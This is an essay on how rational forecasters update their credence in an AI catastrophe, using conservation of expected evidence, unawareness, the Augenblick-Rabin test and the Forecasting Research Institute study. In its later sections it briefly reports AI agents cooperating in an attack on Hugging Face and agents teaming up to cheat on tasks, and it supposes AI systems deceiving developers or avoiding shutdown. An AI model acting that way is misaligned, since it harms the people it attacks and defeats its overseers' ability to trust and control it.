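People who find a problem may be tempted to correct it only partly, out of respect for what they used to think. Carlsmith imagines someone who once shared Thorstad's estimate of one in five million. A few years later, after seeing new drones, automated laboratories and a demonstration of an AI system deceiving people, they feel that the risk is more like 20%. They then notice that their estimate has risen by a factor of a million, and that their old self should have given at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching 20%. It might seem more rational to settle on a lower estimate.

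Carlsmith thinks that when someone's credence jumps from a very low estimate to a much higher one, the old estimate may have been far too low, and the person had probably never considered how it might change. The limit on such jumps applies to a credence that was consistent with the person's other beliefs. People make careless estimates far more often than once in a million tries, so a careless estimate explains the jump much better than a one-in-a-million run of evidence.

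He adds that a person's earlier self may have known something they have since forgotten, and that their new fear may be excessive. Both are reasons to review the old arguments. The person may also have received more evidence than they remember, for instance if many experts gradually came to share the concern. But having publicly stated an estimate is not a reason to stay near it.

Carlsmith applied this to his own 5%. By the 1/x rule, he should have thought it less than 50% likely that the figure would ever more than double. He allowed that the evidence he had received in the meantime might have justified the change, but also that he might simply have been wrong. He gives the same advice to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, since they might otherwise overlook the development that prevents it. He thinks people usually fail to change their minds fast enough because of embarrassment,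 loyalty to a group and concern for status, much more than out of respect for their earlier reasoning. He therefore asks others to point out that someone was wrong without mocking them for changing their mind.

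## What about warnings nobody could describe in advance?

A physicist in 1890 could have estimated the probability that a well-tested law would fail its next test, but not the probability that Einstein's special theory of relativity was true, because nobody had proposed it yet.

Thinking a claim improbable is different from never having considered it. Suppose someone gives a claim a one-in-a-million chance. If she then finds evidence that is a million times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, her credence rises to about 50%. Someone who has never thought of the claim has no credence to update. If we treat her missing credence as zero, no evidence could ever raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

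Philosophers and economists call this condition unawareness, and they call coming to consider a new possibility awareness growth. Unawareness differs from failing to work out what one's beliefs imply, because the unaware person lacks an idea that the reasoning requires. It also differs from being surprised by the date or severity of an incident one had forecast, because someone who forecasts an incident has some opinion, however vague, about both.

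### Where the derivation stops

Conservation of expected evidence averages over the things a person might learn. If she lists them as E₁ to Eₙ, and they are mutually exclusive and cover every case she can think of, then

P(H) = P(H|E₁) × P(E₁) + … + P(H|Eₙ) × P(Eₙ)

Suppose she then learns N, which is not on the list. She had no P(N) or P(H|N), so her average, even if she calculated it correctly, did not include the credence in H she holds after learning N. Conditionalization can't help her, because her credences in E₁ to Eₙ already add up to 100%. That leaves zero for anything incompatible with them, and conditionalization never raises a credence of zero.

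So the argument for updating early fails at its second step, which assumes that the person will end up with one of the credences she has already averaged. The 1/x rule depends on the same average. If a possibility she had never considered raises her credence in catastrophe tenfold, it doesn't follow that she was inconsistent beforehand or that the jump was a one-in-ten event.

### A route on nobody's list

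Philosophers disagree about what a person should do when this happens. An invented example shows how much their answers differ. Suppose an observer gives 6% to misaligned AI causing a catastrophe by route A, 4% to a catastrophe by route B, and 90% to no catastrophe. An incident then reveals a route that was on nobody's list. The example has to leave this route unnamed, because any route that someone can describe is already on somebody's list. The incident does little harm, but everyone who reads the investigation can see that the same thing could happen on a much larger scale. The observer decides that the new route deserves 5%, so she has to take five percentage points from her other probabilities.

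| | Before | After, if she keeps the ratio of each old route to safety | After, if she keeps the ratio of all catastrophe to safety | If she had held back 5% for "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 6% | 5.7% | 3% | 5.7% |
| Route B | 4% | 3.8% | 2% | 3.8% |
| New route | not considered | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 85.5% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Catastrophe in total | 10% | 14.5% | 10% | 14.5% |

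The last column describes someone who from the start included a catch-all hypothesis for every route she hadn't thought of. Conservation of expected evidence works as usual for her. Her credence in catastrophe was 14.5% before the incident. When she learns of the new route, she moves some or all of the catch-all's 5% to it, and her total stays at 14.5% unless the incident also makes catastrophe look more likely.

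The philosopher Abner Shimony was an early advocate of this idea, in 1970, and John Earman later considered a catch-all that stands for the falsity of every theory proposed so far. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the idea makes sense as a general account. They argue that a person can understand "everything else" only if she has some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, from which she subtracts the ones on her list, and it is hard to see how she could have that grasp. They also point out that many people never think about what they might have missed, so a model that gives everybody a catch-all would misdescribe them. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that this case against catch-alls fails. On de Canson's view, a person's awareness grows when she becomes better able to tell possibilities apart, and standard Bayesianism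 is well suited to describe this.

The main alternative comes from economics. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model a decision maker whose set of possibilities expands. Under their rule, the ratio between the probabilities of any two old possibilities stays the same when a new one appears. If P is her credence before and P⁺ her credence after, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

The second column of figures follows this rule. The probabilities of route A, route B and the safe outcome all shrink by a twentieth to make room for the new route, so route A is still one and a half times as probable as route B. The rule doesn't determine how much probability to give the new route. If the observer gives it 1%, her credence in catastrophe rises to 10.9%, and if she gives it 20%, it rises to 28%.

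Karni and Vierø also distinguish discovering new acts and consequences from discovering new links between known ones. Most unforeseen routes to an AI catastrophe would probably be new links. People already know that companies train AI systems and that humanity could die out. They would discover that the first could lead to the second in a way they had treated as impossible.

### Which ratio should stay the same?

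The third column also keeps the nine-to-one ratio of safety to catastrophe. The observer had considered both outcomes before the incident, so the rule seems to cover this ratio too. But she can't keep both this ratio and the ratio of safety to each old route to catastrophe unless she gives the new route a probability of zero.

Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) raises this problem with two examples. In one, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest knows of, so the chance that the singer is a tenant is 50%. Then the guest realizes there might be another tenant. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, which raises the chance that the singer is a tenant above 50%.

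In the other example, someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They assign 50% to heads and 50% to tails, and therefore 50% to a lion. They then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. They should keep heads and tails equally likely and lower the chance of a lion. The two cases are formally identical, so no rule that uses only the earlier credences can give the right answer in both.

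The observer's 10% could resemble either case. She may have reached it by listing the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and adding up their probabilities, as the guest counted the people who might be in the shower. If so, a new route should raise her total. Or she may have reached it without thinking about routes, perhaps because she believes there is a 10% chance that humans will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, by whatever means. In that case, the new route is like Stonehenge on the coin, and her total should stay at 10%.

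People who put the risk near zero because they can't see how AI could kill everyone are in the first position, so learning of a convincing way it could happen is a strong reason for them to worry more. Someone who has always said that the details don't matter can't treat each newly discovered way as another reason to worry.

Steele and Stefánsson give other counterexamples, in which the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and concludes they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they may be planning his surprise birthday party, which hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, though he had already considered both.

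In their other everyday example, someone deciding whether to see a foreign film wonders whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. She knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film will be a thriller. Someone might object that she is only catching up with a conclusion she could have reached before. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most of what she needed, but lacked a necessary link until she thought about the language.

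An AI incident could easily work the same way. Suppose the new route depends on a security weakness that also doubles the probability of route A relative to both route B and safety. If the observer still gives the new route 5%, her credence in route A rises to about 10.8%, and her credence in catastrophe to about 19%. This breaks the ratio rule but doesn't seem irrational. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines which credences should stay the same when awareness grows. They allow that the ratio rule is reasonable where the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones.

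Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks Mahtani's cases show that a step is missing. He proposes that people first revise their picture of what is possible and then extend their credences to it. In his view, philosophers need a theory of that revision before they can say which ratios of credences to preserve.

### Opinions about things one has never considered

Mahtani suggests that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. In her example, the guest in Bob's flat hears the singer shout that she and Bob are both tenants. The news is only a mild surprise if this is the guest's first visit, to what looks like communal accommodation, but it is astonishing if the guest is an old friend who has often stayed in the small flat and has never heard of another tenant. In neither case had the guest thought of another tenant.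 Something in the guest's mind must explain the difference, and Mahtani argues that it is an attitude towards the unconsidered possibility, which might show in how the guest would have bet on it if offered the chance.

This offers a way to test an observer who says that an incident was on nobody's list. If she reads the investigation and thinks "of course", she would probably have accepted a bet on something like it at reasonable odds, so she already had a credence in it and should have included it in her average. If she is astonished, she had either a very low credence or none. The test isn't perfect, since hindsight makes many things look obvious. Mahtani also doesn't claim that her account covers radically new concepts like special relativity, about which nobody in 1890 had even a hidden opinion.

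### Foreseeing the kind without the details

People also plan for things they can't describe. Someone may drive to work instead of cycling because of the chance of "some unusual incident on the road", without listing possibilities such as collisions or fallen trees. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can have credences in unspecific claims like this, and that abstractness seems to be a matter of degree.

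One such claim is that within five years, some AI system will act against its instructions in a way that surprises its builders. An observer can estimate how likely this is and how worried she would be if it happened. Suppose she gives it a 70% probability and expects that it would leave her, on average, with a 12% credence in catastrophe. Since 70% of 12% is 8.4%, her credence today should be at least 8.4%. She doesn't need to know what the surprise will be. Very few people foresaw that hundreds of supposedly isolated AI agents would cooperate in the attack on Hugging Face, but many could have foreseen that AI agents would eventually do something their makers had not thought of.

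Philosophers have extended van Fraassen's reflection principle to discoveries nobody can describe in advance. If a person expects only to become aware of more possibilities, and doesn't expect to panic or reason badly, her credence today should equal the credence she expects to have afterwards. If she violates this, a bookmaker who knows how her credences will change can guarantee her a loss much as before, even if neither of them knows what she will discover.

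The extended principle is weaker than the ratio rule. Suppose she gives routes A and B 4% each. She expects the next surprise to raise one to 6% and lower the other to 2%, but has no idea which. She is certain that the ratio between them will change from one-to-one to three-to-one. She still satisfies the principle, because the credence she expects to have in each route is 4%.

The extended principle applies only if a person has some expectation about how a surprise would affect her credence in catastrophe. If she can't say whether it would make her more or less worried, she has no expected credence for her present one to match, so unawareness is a sound objection to updating early. The objection is weak if she says that nobody can know what the warning will be but is certain that it will frighten her.

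### When almost any fact would point the same way

Yudkowsky has made a stronger claim, which seems to conflict with his own rule. In an essay about AI forecasting, he criticised people who estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing machines' computing power with the brain's. He thought brains and AI systems would use computation so differently that the comparison was useless, though he couldn't say exactly how they would differ. He argued that people should still be able to see that almost any specific fact they learned about how the two work would move them away from the comparison. He said that after learning about other subjects, he had realised he could have predicted which way nearly everything he learned would push him.

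Some readers thought this violated conservation of expected evidence, but Yudkowsky was applying that rule, under which a person can't expect, on average, to become more confident. Suppose someone gives a claim 20% and thinks that each of the facts she might learn would raise it to 30% or more. The average of her possible future credences is then at least 30%, but it has to equal her current 20%. If she is right about what the facts would do, her 20% is too low, and she should raise it until some of the facts she might learn would lower it. Yudkowsky was asking for this correction.

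People often make the same mistake when planning a project. Suppose someone expects a renovation to take ten weeks if nothing goes wrong. They can't say what will go wrong, but any setback they can imagine would add time. If there is an 80% chance of a setback, and a setback adds five weeks on average, they should expect the renovation to take 14 weeks. People often estimate ten weeks anyway, then raise the estimate each time something specific goes wrong.

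The word "almost" matters in Yudkowsky's claim because a few facts that would lower a person's credence a lot can balance many that would raise it slightly. To know whether to update, she has to estimate both how many facts of each kind there are and how far each kind would move her credence.

Yudkowsky was also describing his experience in hindsight, which can make a series of changes look predictable when it wasn't. Anyone who thinks almost everything they learn about AI makes them more worried could test whether the changes are predictable by writing down, before reading each new investigation or technical report, which way they expect it to move them. If they usually predict more worry and are usually right, and the changes toward less worry aren't large enough to offset the increases, they should already be more worried.

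### How much to hold back

A person who accepts that her list is incomplete still has to decide how much probability to reserve for what is missing. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose model Steele and Stefánsson describe, base that probability on how often she has been surprised before.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate how likely it is that the next animal caught in a new area will belong to a species they haven't seen. A standard estimate is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the total number of animals caught. Suppose an observer has records of 40 AI incidents, and six of them happened in a way that appears only once in the records. She would then give the next incident a 15% chance of happening in a new way. If that chance stayed the same, the chance of at least one new way among the next five would be about 56%. This is a rough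 guide, because it assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, and AI systems change quickly. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the new kind of incident would be.

The direction of the surprises matters as much as their frequency. Suppose she would be at 10% if nothing unforeseen happened, and she thinks there is a 10% chance of an unforeseen discovery that would raise her credence to 40%. Her credence should then be 13%. But someone might also discover a way to control AI systems that nobody has thought of, or an obstacle that makes one of the feared routes impossible. If she gives a 10% chance to a reassuring discovery like this, and it would lower her credence to 1%, her credence today should be 12.1%. If she gives it a 30% chance instead, her credence should be 10.3%, almost what it would be without any surprises.

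A model of awareness growth also has to allow for discoveries that rule out something a person had thought possible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend Karni and Vierø's earlier approach to include them. Suppose the observer with routes A and B makes a discovery that rules out route A. If she keeps the ratio between her credences in route B and safety the same, her credence in catastrophe falls from 10% to about 4.3%.

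Someone with a low credence in catastrophe has more room to move up than down, so alarming surprises can affect her average more than reassuring ones. The opposite is true of someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. Suppose his credence would be 95% if nothing unforeseen happened, but he gives a 10% chance to an unforeseen discovery that would lower it to 50%. His credence today should be 90.5%. If he counts unknown dangers as a reason for worry, he has to count unknown remedies too.

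### Longer horizons

Unforeseen possibilities account for a larger share of the probability in longer forecasts. Early industrialists didn't know that their new methods of manufacturing and transport would eventually change the climate. Most people who watched the first computers exchange data in the 1960s didn't imagine that people would carry networked computers in their pockets. If each decade has a 10% chance of producing something important that nobody could have described at the start, the chance that a century will produce at least one is about 65%.

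Solar geoengineering is a current example. One proposal is to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policymaker might think it worthwhile given every outcome she can describe, and still decide against it because of the ones she can't. She is then treating the unknown side effects as probable and bad enough to outweigh the benefits she can foresee. Someone else might expect them to be mild. Neither can support an estimate by listing the side effects, so both have to rely on how unforeseen effects of earlier technologies turned out and on whether this one is similar.

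An estimate of the risk from AI over several centuries depends heavily on judgements of this kind. Conservation of expected evidence still applies if a person has definite credences about surprises and how they would change her beliefs, but it can't supply those credences. Over the next few years, much more of the probability is on events that people can already describe at least in kind, such as a system deceiving its developers or attacking a target nobody gave it. The observer can estimate how likely these events are and how worried each would leave her, and she should still do so even though stranger events are possible.

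## Do people update ahead of AI warnings in practice?

Researchers can check whether people's credences in an AI catastrophe change over time in the way conservation of expected evidence requires, even though nobody knows the right credence. The economists Augenblick and Rabin worked out a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2021). The test needs only a record of what someone believed and when.

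### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a person's credence moves with how much their uncertainty falls. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the credence, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

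In one of their examples, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and, after each toss, updates her credence that both will land heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. After the second toss she knows the answer, so her uncertainty is zero.

| Tosses | Her credence | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
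| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The two measures differ in every single case and agree only on average. To see why, take one change of credence from p to q. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty comes to

(1 − 2p) × (q − p)

By conservation of expected evidence, the expected value of q is p, so this difference averages zero. If someone's credence is below 50% and tends to rise, the average is positive, and economists call this surplus excess movement. Carlsmith's complacent person, who is at 18% but would jump to 50% if GPT-6 were scary smart, has an expected surplus of about 0.15. Many records like this person's, combined, would show much more movement than learning.

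The test can miss predictable updates. Someone who always went from 50% to 75% would pass, because the factor (1 − 2p) is zero at a credence of 50%. Careless reporting can also produce a large surplus, because a figure that was too low by accident will usually be higher next time. Augenblick and Rabin find that small reporting errors change the result little, while very large ones change it substantially, although they would count errors that large as a failing in themselves.

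### What one forecast can show

A single record of beliefs can move too much to have plausibly come from a Bayesian. Augenblick and Rabin use Markov's inequality to show that a Bayesian who starts at 50% and ends certain has at most a 5% chance of movement above 5, which would take about twenty swings between 25% and 75%. They then lower this cutoff to about 2.1, and their numerical results suggest it is nearer 1.3, or about five such swings.

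They also show that no single record of someone's beliefs can contain too little movement to be consistent with correct updating. Suppose a politician has a 50% chance of winning an election and will lose only if he makes a gaffe. Half the time he never makes one, and the credence of an observer who makes no mistakes climbs from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, with almost no movement as they define it.

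A steady upward drift is weak evidence that a forecaster of AI risk was slow to update, and the size of the rise is better evidence. By the 1/x rule, someone at 10% should have given at most a 20% chance to ever reaching 50%, whether in one jump or in forty steps of one point. But a forecaster who updates correctly could still see such a rise up to one time in five, so a convincing test needs many forecasts about separate events.

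### Forecasters, markets and wages

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty warranted. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so this seems to be a trait of the individual forecaster. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement roughly matched the reduction in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

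People who don't forecast as a hobby may do much worse. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to a representative survey of Americans' wage expectations and found more than five times as much movement as reduction in uncertainty. The paper's simulations suggest that reporting errors alone are unlikely to explain this. Respondents also changed their expectations more after a wage offer that was better than expected.

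A surplus of movement doesn't mean that people overreact to everything. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same equality to study how the surplus varies with the strength of the evidence, and reports the pattern its title describes. If the pattern held for AI, people would overreact to incidents that specialists had expected, which are weak evidence, and underreact to the rare development that should change their minds a great deal. Nobody has shown that it does, but the pattern suggests that people could both overreact to AI news and be too slow to worry about AI.

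Two analyses look at Metaculus itself. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examines Scott Alexander's worry that a platform's average can lag because it still counts old forecasts. In his example, forecasters at the start of a war give an 80% chance of an occupation, and events soon show that the chance is nearer 10%. If a few new people forecast 10% each day while the old forecasts still count, the average falls slowly and predictably, even though each new forecaster is right.

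The analyst looked for this in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by checking whether a rise one day made a rise the next day more likely. In general it made a fall more likely, probably because forecasts on questions with few participants are noisy. Only the most popular questions showed any momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next, and the analyst described having to "torture the data" to find it.

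The other analysis, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, applied Augenblick and Rabin's measures to 5,335 questions, 199 of them about AI, using data from March 2023. It covered only the second half of each question's life because early forecasts may be less reliable.

| | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Average reduction in uncertainty | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
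| Ratio of the two | 1.25 | 1.52 |

The analysis concludes that Bayesian updating can't be rejected, but it bases this on the average significance level of individual questions, and one question rarely provides enough evidence to settle the matter. Augenblick and Rabin recommend pooling forecasts until their total movement is at least 3. The 199 AI questions have a total movement of about 4.4, so a pooled test was possible, though some of them depend on the same news and so aren't independent. The set also includes questions about quantities, for which p × (1 − p) is not the right measure of uncertainty. The 52% surplus on AI questions could be real or noise.

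None of these studies involves credence in an AI catastrophe. They show how well people update on questions that eventually get resolved, and on those questions the Metaculus crowd does not seem to lag by much.

### A collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

The closest thing to a study of how people expect to react to AI warnings is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and two specialists, had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at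 Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is slightly broader than the hypothesis H in the earlier examples, because the cause need not be misalignment. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

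The participants also looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. From about 250 ideas, the researchers chose a few dozen for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each event, participants gave the chance that it would happen and the chance of a catastrophe if it did. The argument for updating early depends on both numbers, which people seldom write down.

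The researchers calculated the third number, the chance of a catastrophe if the event did not happen, from the other answers. The results therefore had to satisfy conservation of expected evidence, so the study can't show whether people obey it unprompted. The researchers still dropped thirteen answers, 2% of the total, as logically incoherent.

### How sceptics expect to react to a deadly warning

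A post on an online forum misreported this study when citing it as evidence that sceptics are almost impossible to move. The post said that AI incidents that escalated until they had killed 100,000 people would raise the sceptics' estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%, but the study gives that figure for a different, milder event.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens |
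|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| Escalating warnings (ten-minute forecast) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| Escalating warnings (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Evaluators find dangerous abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |

"One warning" means that an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days. "Escalating warnings" means that an event of roughly that kind is followed within three years by a worse one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. After thinking about escalating warnings for an hour, the median sceptic expected to reach 1.3%, about thirteen times the starting figure.

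The sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.25% is coherent only if they gave the single warning at most a 40% chance (0.10 / 0.25), because a credence after an event can't exceed the credence before it divided by the event's probability. They gave the warning a 3% chance, well under that limit. For escalating warnings, their estimate of 1.3% is coherent only if they gave those warnings at most a 7.7% chance, and they gave them about a quarter of one percent.

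On those figures, the sceptics treated the single warning as about 2.5 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. The warning could be an event that kills 10,000 people, but it could also be a faulty trading system losing $10 billion in an afternoon, which may explain why the ratio isn't higher. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants imagined different events where the wording left room for it. For an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person might picture one defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture one that only technically fits the wording. They might react in the same way to the same actual event.

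All these figures are medians, and each may come from a different person, so a row may not match any one person's beliefs. They also depend on how long people thought. The concerned group's estimate after escalating warnings fell from 37% in the ten-minute version to 17% in the one-hour version, below the 25% they started from. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Someone might become less worried after two disasters if they expected governments to respond forcefully, but the spread is so wide that the median isn't very informative.

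Rosenberg and colleagues use the 1/x rule to point out that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that it will rise above 1%. This is one reason the near-term questions had so little effect on the sceptics' estimates on average.

### Whose minds would change?

The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would become worried. The sceptics gave a 5% chance that by 2030 the median superforecaster from an earlier tournament would put AI extinction at 5% or more, and expected their own estimate to be 1% if that happened. The median in that tournament had been 0.38%. A person whose estimate is 0.38% can consistently give at most a 7.6% chance of later reaching 5%. If a group's median behaves roughly like one person's credence, the sceptics' answer is consistent and not far below the limit. For the concerned group, the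 most informative question due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance and expected it to lower their own estimate to 6%. The sceptics expected it to have no effect on theirs.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers' changes of mind as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up. This is close to applying the reflection principle to people whose judgement one already trusts. But if peers who trust each other all wait for the others to worry first, they may wait a long time. Each could instead ask what evidence would convince the others and how likely that evidence is.

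The study also describes a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael, who each satisfy the rule and still expect the other's view to change. The question was whether the research group METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

| | Chance of that finding | Catastrophe now | If found | If not found |
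|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael expects her estimate to stay at 22.9% on average. Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does, so Blake expects her estimate to average about 21.1% (15% of 30.5% plus 85% of 19.4%). Blake can expect Yael to lower her estimate over the next few years, but she has no reason to do so now unless she comes to share Blake's forecast. People who complain that others update in predictable directions are often in Blake's position. The others look predictable because the two sides disagree about what will happen.

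### Reactions to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to respond. This gave the researchers an unplanned check on whether people react as they say they will. Concerned participants mostly expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their risk estimates. They gave an 80% chance that the US government would, by 2030, require testing of AI systems before deployment, and expected their risk estimate to be 21% whether or not it did. Yet six of the eleven lowered their estimates during the project, three of them citing policy responses, and none raised theirs.

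One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because more people were taking the risk seriously and a slowdown looked more likely. Someone at 60% can consistently give up to a 57% chance of ever falling to 30%, so the size of the drop isn't suspicious. Another went from 25% to 20% because the response had exceeded "(fairly high) expectations", which is an ordinary reaction to a surprise. The third went from 21% to 18% and said they had hardly considered regulation in their original estimate. They could have made most of that change before GPT-4 by thinking longer about how governments respond to alarming technologies.

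Three people are too few to prove a general habit, and Rosenberg and colleagues say only that the two sets of answers seem inconsistent. Carlsmith was worried about people who became more frightened after GPT-4, but these three became less frightened, because a model that impresses the public also changes what the public and its governments do. Anyone forecasting their own reaction to a warning has to consider how the public and governments will respond to it. If they expect a strong response, a warning may well leave them calmer, and their estimate today should reflect that.

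### What arrival dates can show

Many of the forecasts people follow most closely are about when some kind of advanced AI will arrive. Forecasters aren't necessarily more worried when their predicted date moves closer, or slow to update if it keeps doing so.

Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of expected dates can't support the second conclusion. If someone reports only the expected value of a quantity, then for any series of reports, there is some kind of evidence that would make that series very likely. A credence that went back and forth between 1% and 99% would be very surprising, but an expected value that went back and forth between 1 and 99 would not be if the quantity could lie anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Whether a five-year change in an expected date is large therefore depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. For dates, the expected movement should equal the expected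 reduction in variance, a measure of how spread out the possible dates are, so a test needs the forecaster's whole distribution.

Forecasters often report median dates, which is a further problem because a median doesn't have to obey conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will arrive in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2060. Her median is 2030. If she soon learns the truth, her median will either stay at 2030 or move to 2060, so she can foresee that it will move later on average without having made a mistake.

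The Metaculus forecast date for general AI once moved about five years earlier, on evidence that hadn't changed Yudkowsky's own view. He implied that the date would move again within three years, and claimed credit when it did. A critic replied that most Metaculus forecasters would have made the same prediction. A date that uncertain was almost certain to shift that far within three years, and predicting a shift shows skill only if one also predicts its direction more often than chance.

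The collaboration shows that knowing when advanced AI will arrive is of little help in estimating the chance of catastrophe. The two groups gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But their estimates of catastrophe by the same year differed by a factor of more than 160. They disagreed about what would happen after such AI arrived, including how readily AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

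A date for something closer to loss of control is more informative. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a broader set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, the concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the gap in their forecasts for 2100 therefore seems to come from timing. An earlier date for displacement should worry the sceptics in particular, because it would bring dangers they expect centuries from now forward to before 2100.

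The earlier arrival of advanced AI can also be reassuring. The participants considered a year of "transformative growth" before 2070, in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. One concerned participant said that if humanity got through such a year, advanced AI would almost certainly exist and would not have killed everyone by then, so the estimate of catastrophe should fall to perhaps 25%.

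### GPT-6 and the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the release of GPT-6, which OpenAI began that September, look like natural tests of the argument for updating early.

Specialists had foreseen the hacking ability behind the attack on Hugging Face but not the cooperation between agents. In 2023 the participants in the collaboration considered several related events, including one in which AI would be behind at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 and some security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. The sceptics gave this a 10% chance and the concerned group 20%, and both expected it to leave their estimates of catastrophe almost unchanged. The attack on Hugging Face was far less severe than this.

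Another question was whether developers would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The sceptics gave this 5% and the concerned group 30%. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 30% if it happened and about 18% if it didn't. People could disagree about whether agents that formed teams to cheat on their tasks were seeking power, and whether stopping them counts as disabling the system. The concerned participants' updates would depend on the answer, so even people who write down their forecasts may not know how much they should change their minds.

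GPT-6 is a weak test. Carlsmith's figures were only an illustration, so its release can't confirm or refute them. The 2023 participants forecast their reactions to more specific advances, and expected most of these advances to change their views little. The sceptics gave a milestone in AI coding a 70% chance of happening by 2030, and expected their risk estimate to be 0.12% whether or not it happened. If GPT-6's coding ability has made those sceptics much more worried, they misjudged how they would react.

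It is unknown whether they are. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published survey in which the same people gave their credence in catastrophe before and after either event. Many people have said publicly that the attack alarmed them, but those later statements don't show how worried they were in June or how likely they had thought such an attack was. People who were unmoved also have less reason to say anything.

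Even a survey of a thousand people would provide something closer to one observation than to a thousand, because everyone learned of the attack at about the same time. If all their estimates rose at once, that alone wouldn't show that any of them were wrong. The size of the rise would be more useful. Respondents who had recorded Carlsmith's consistent 42%, with an 80% chance of a scary-smart model, could rise to at most 52.5% on that news alone, and anyone who went to 70% would have to name something else they had learned.

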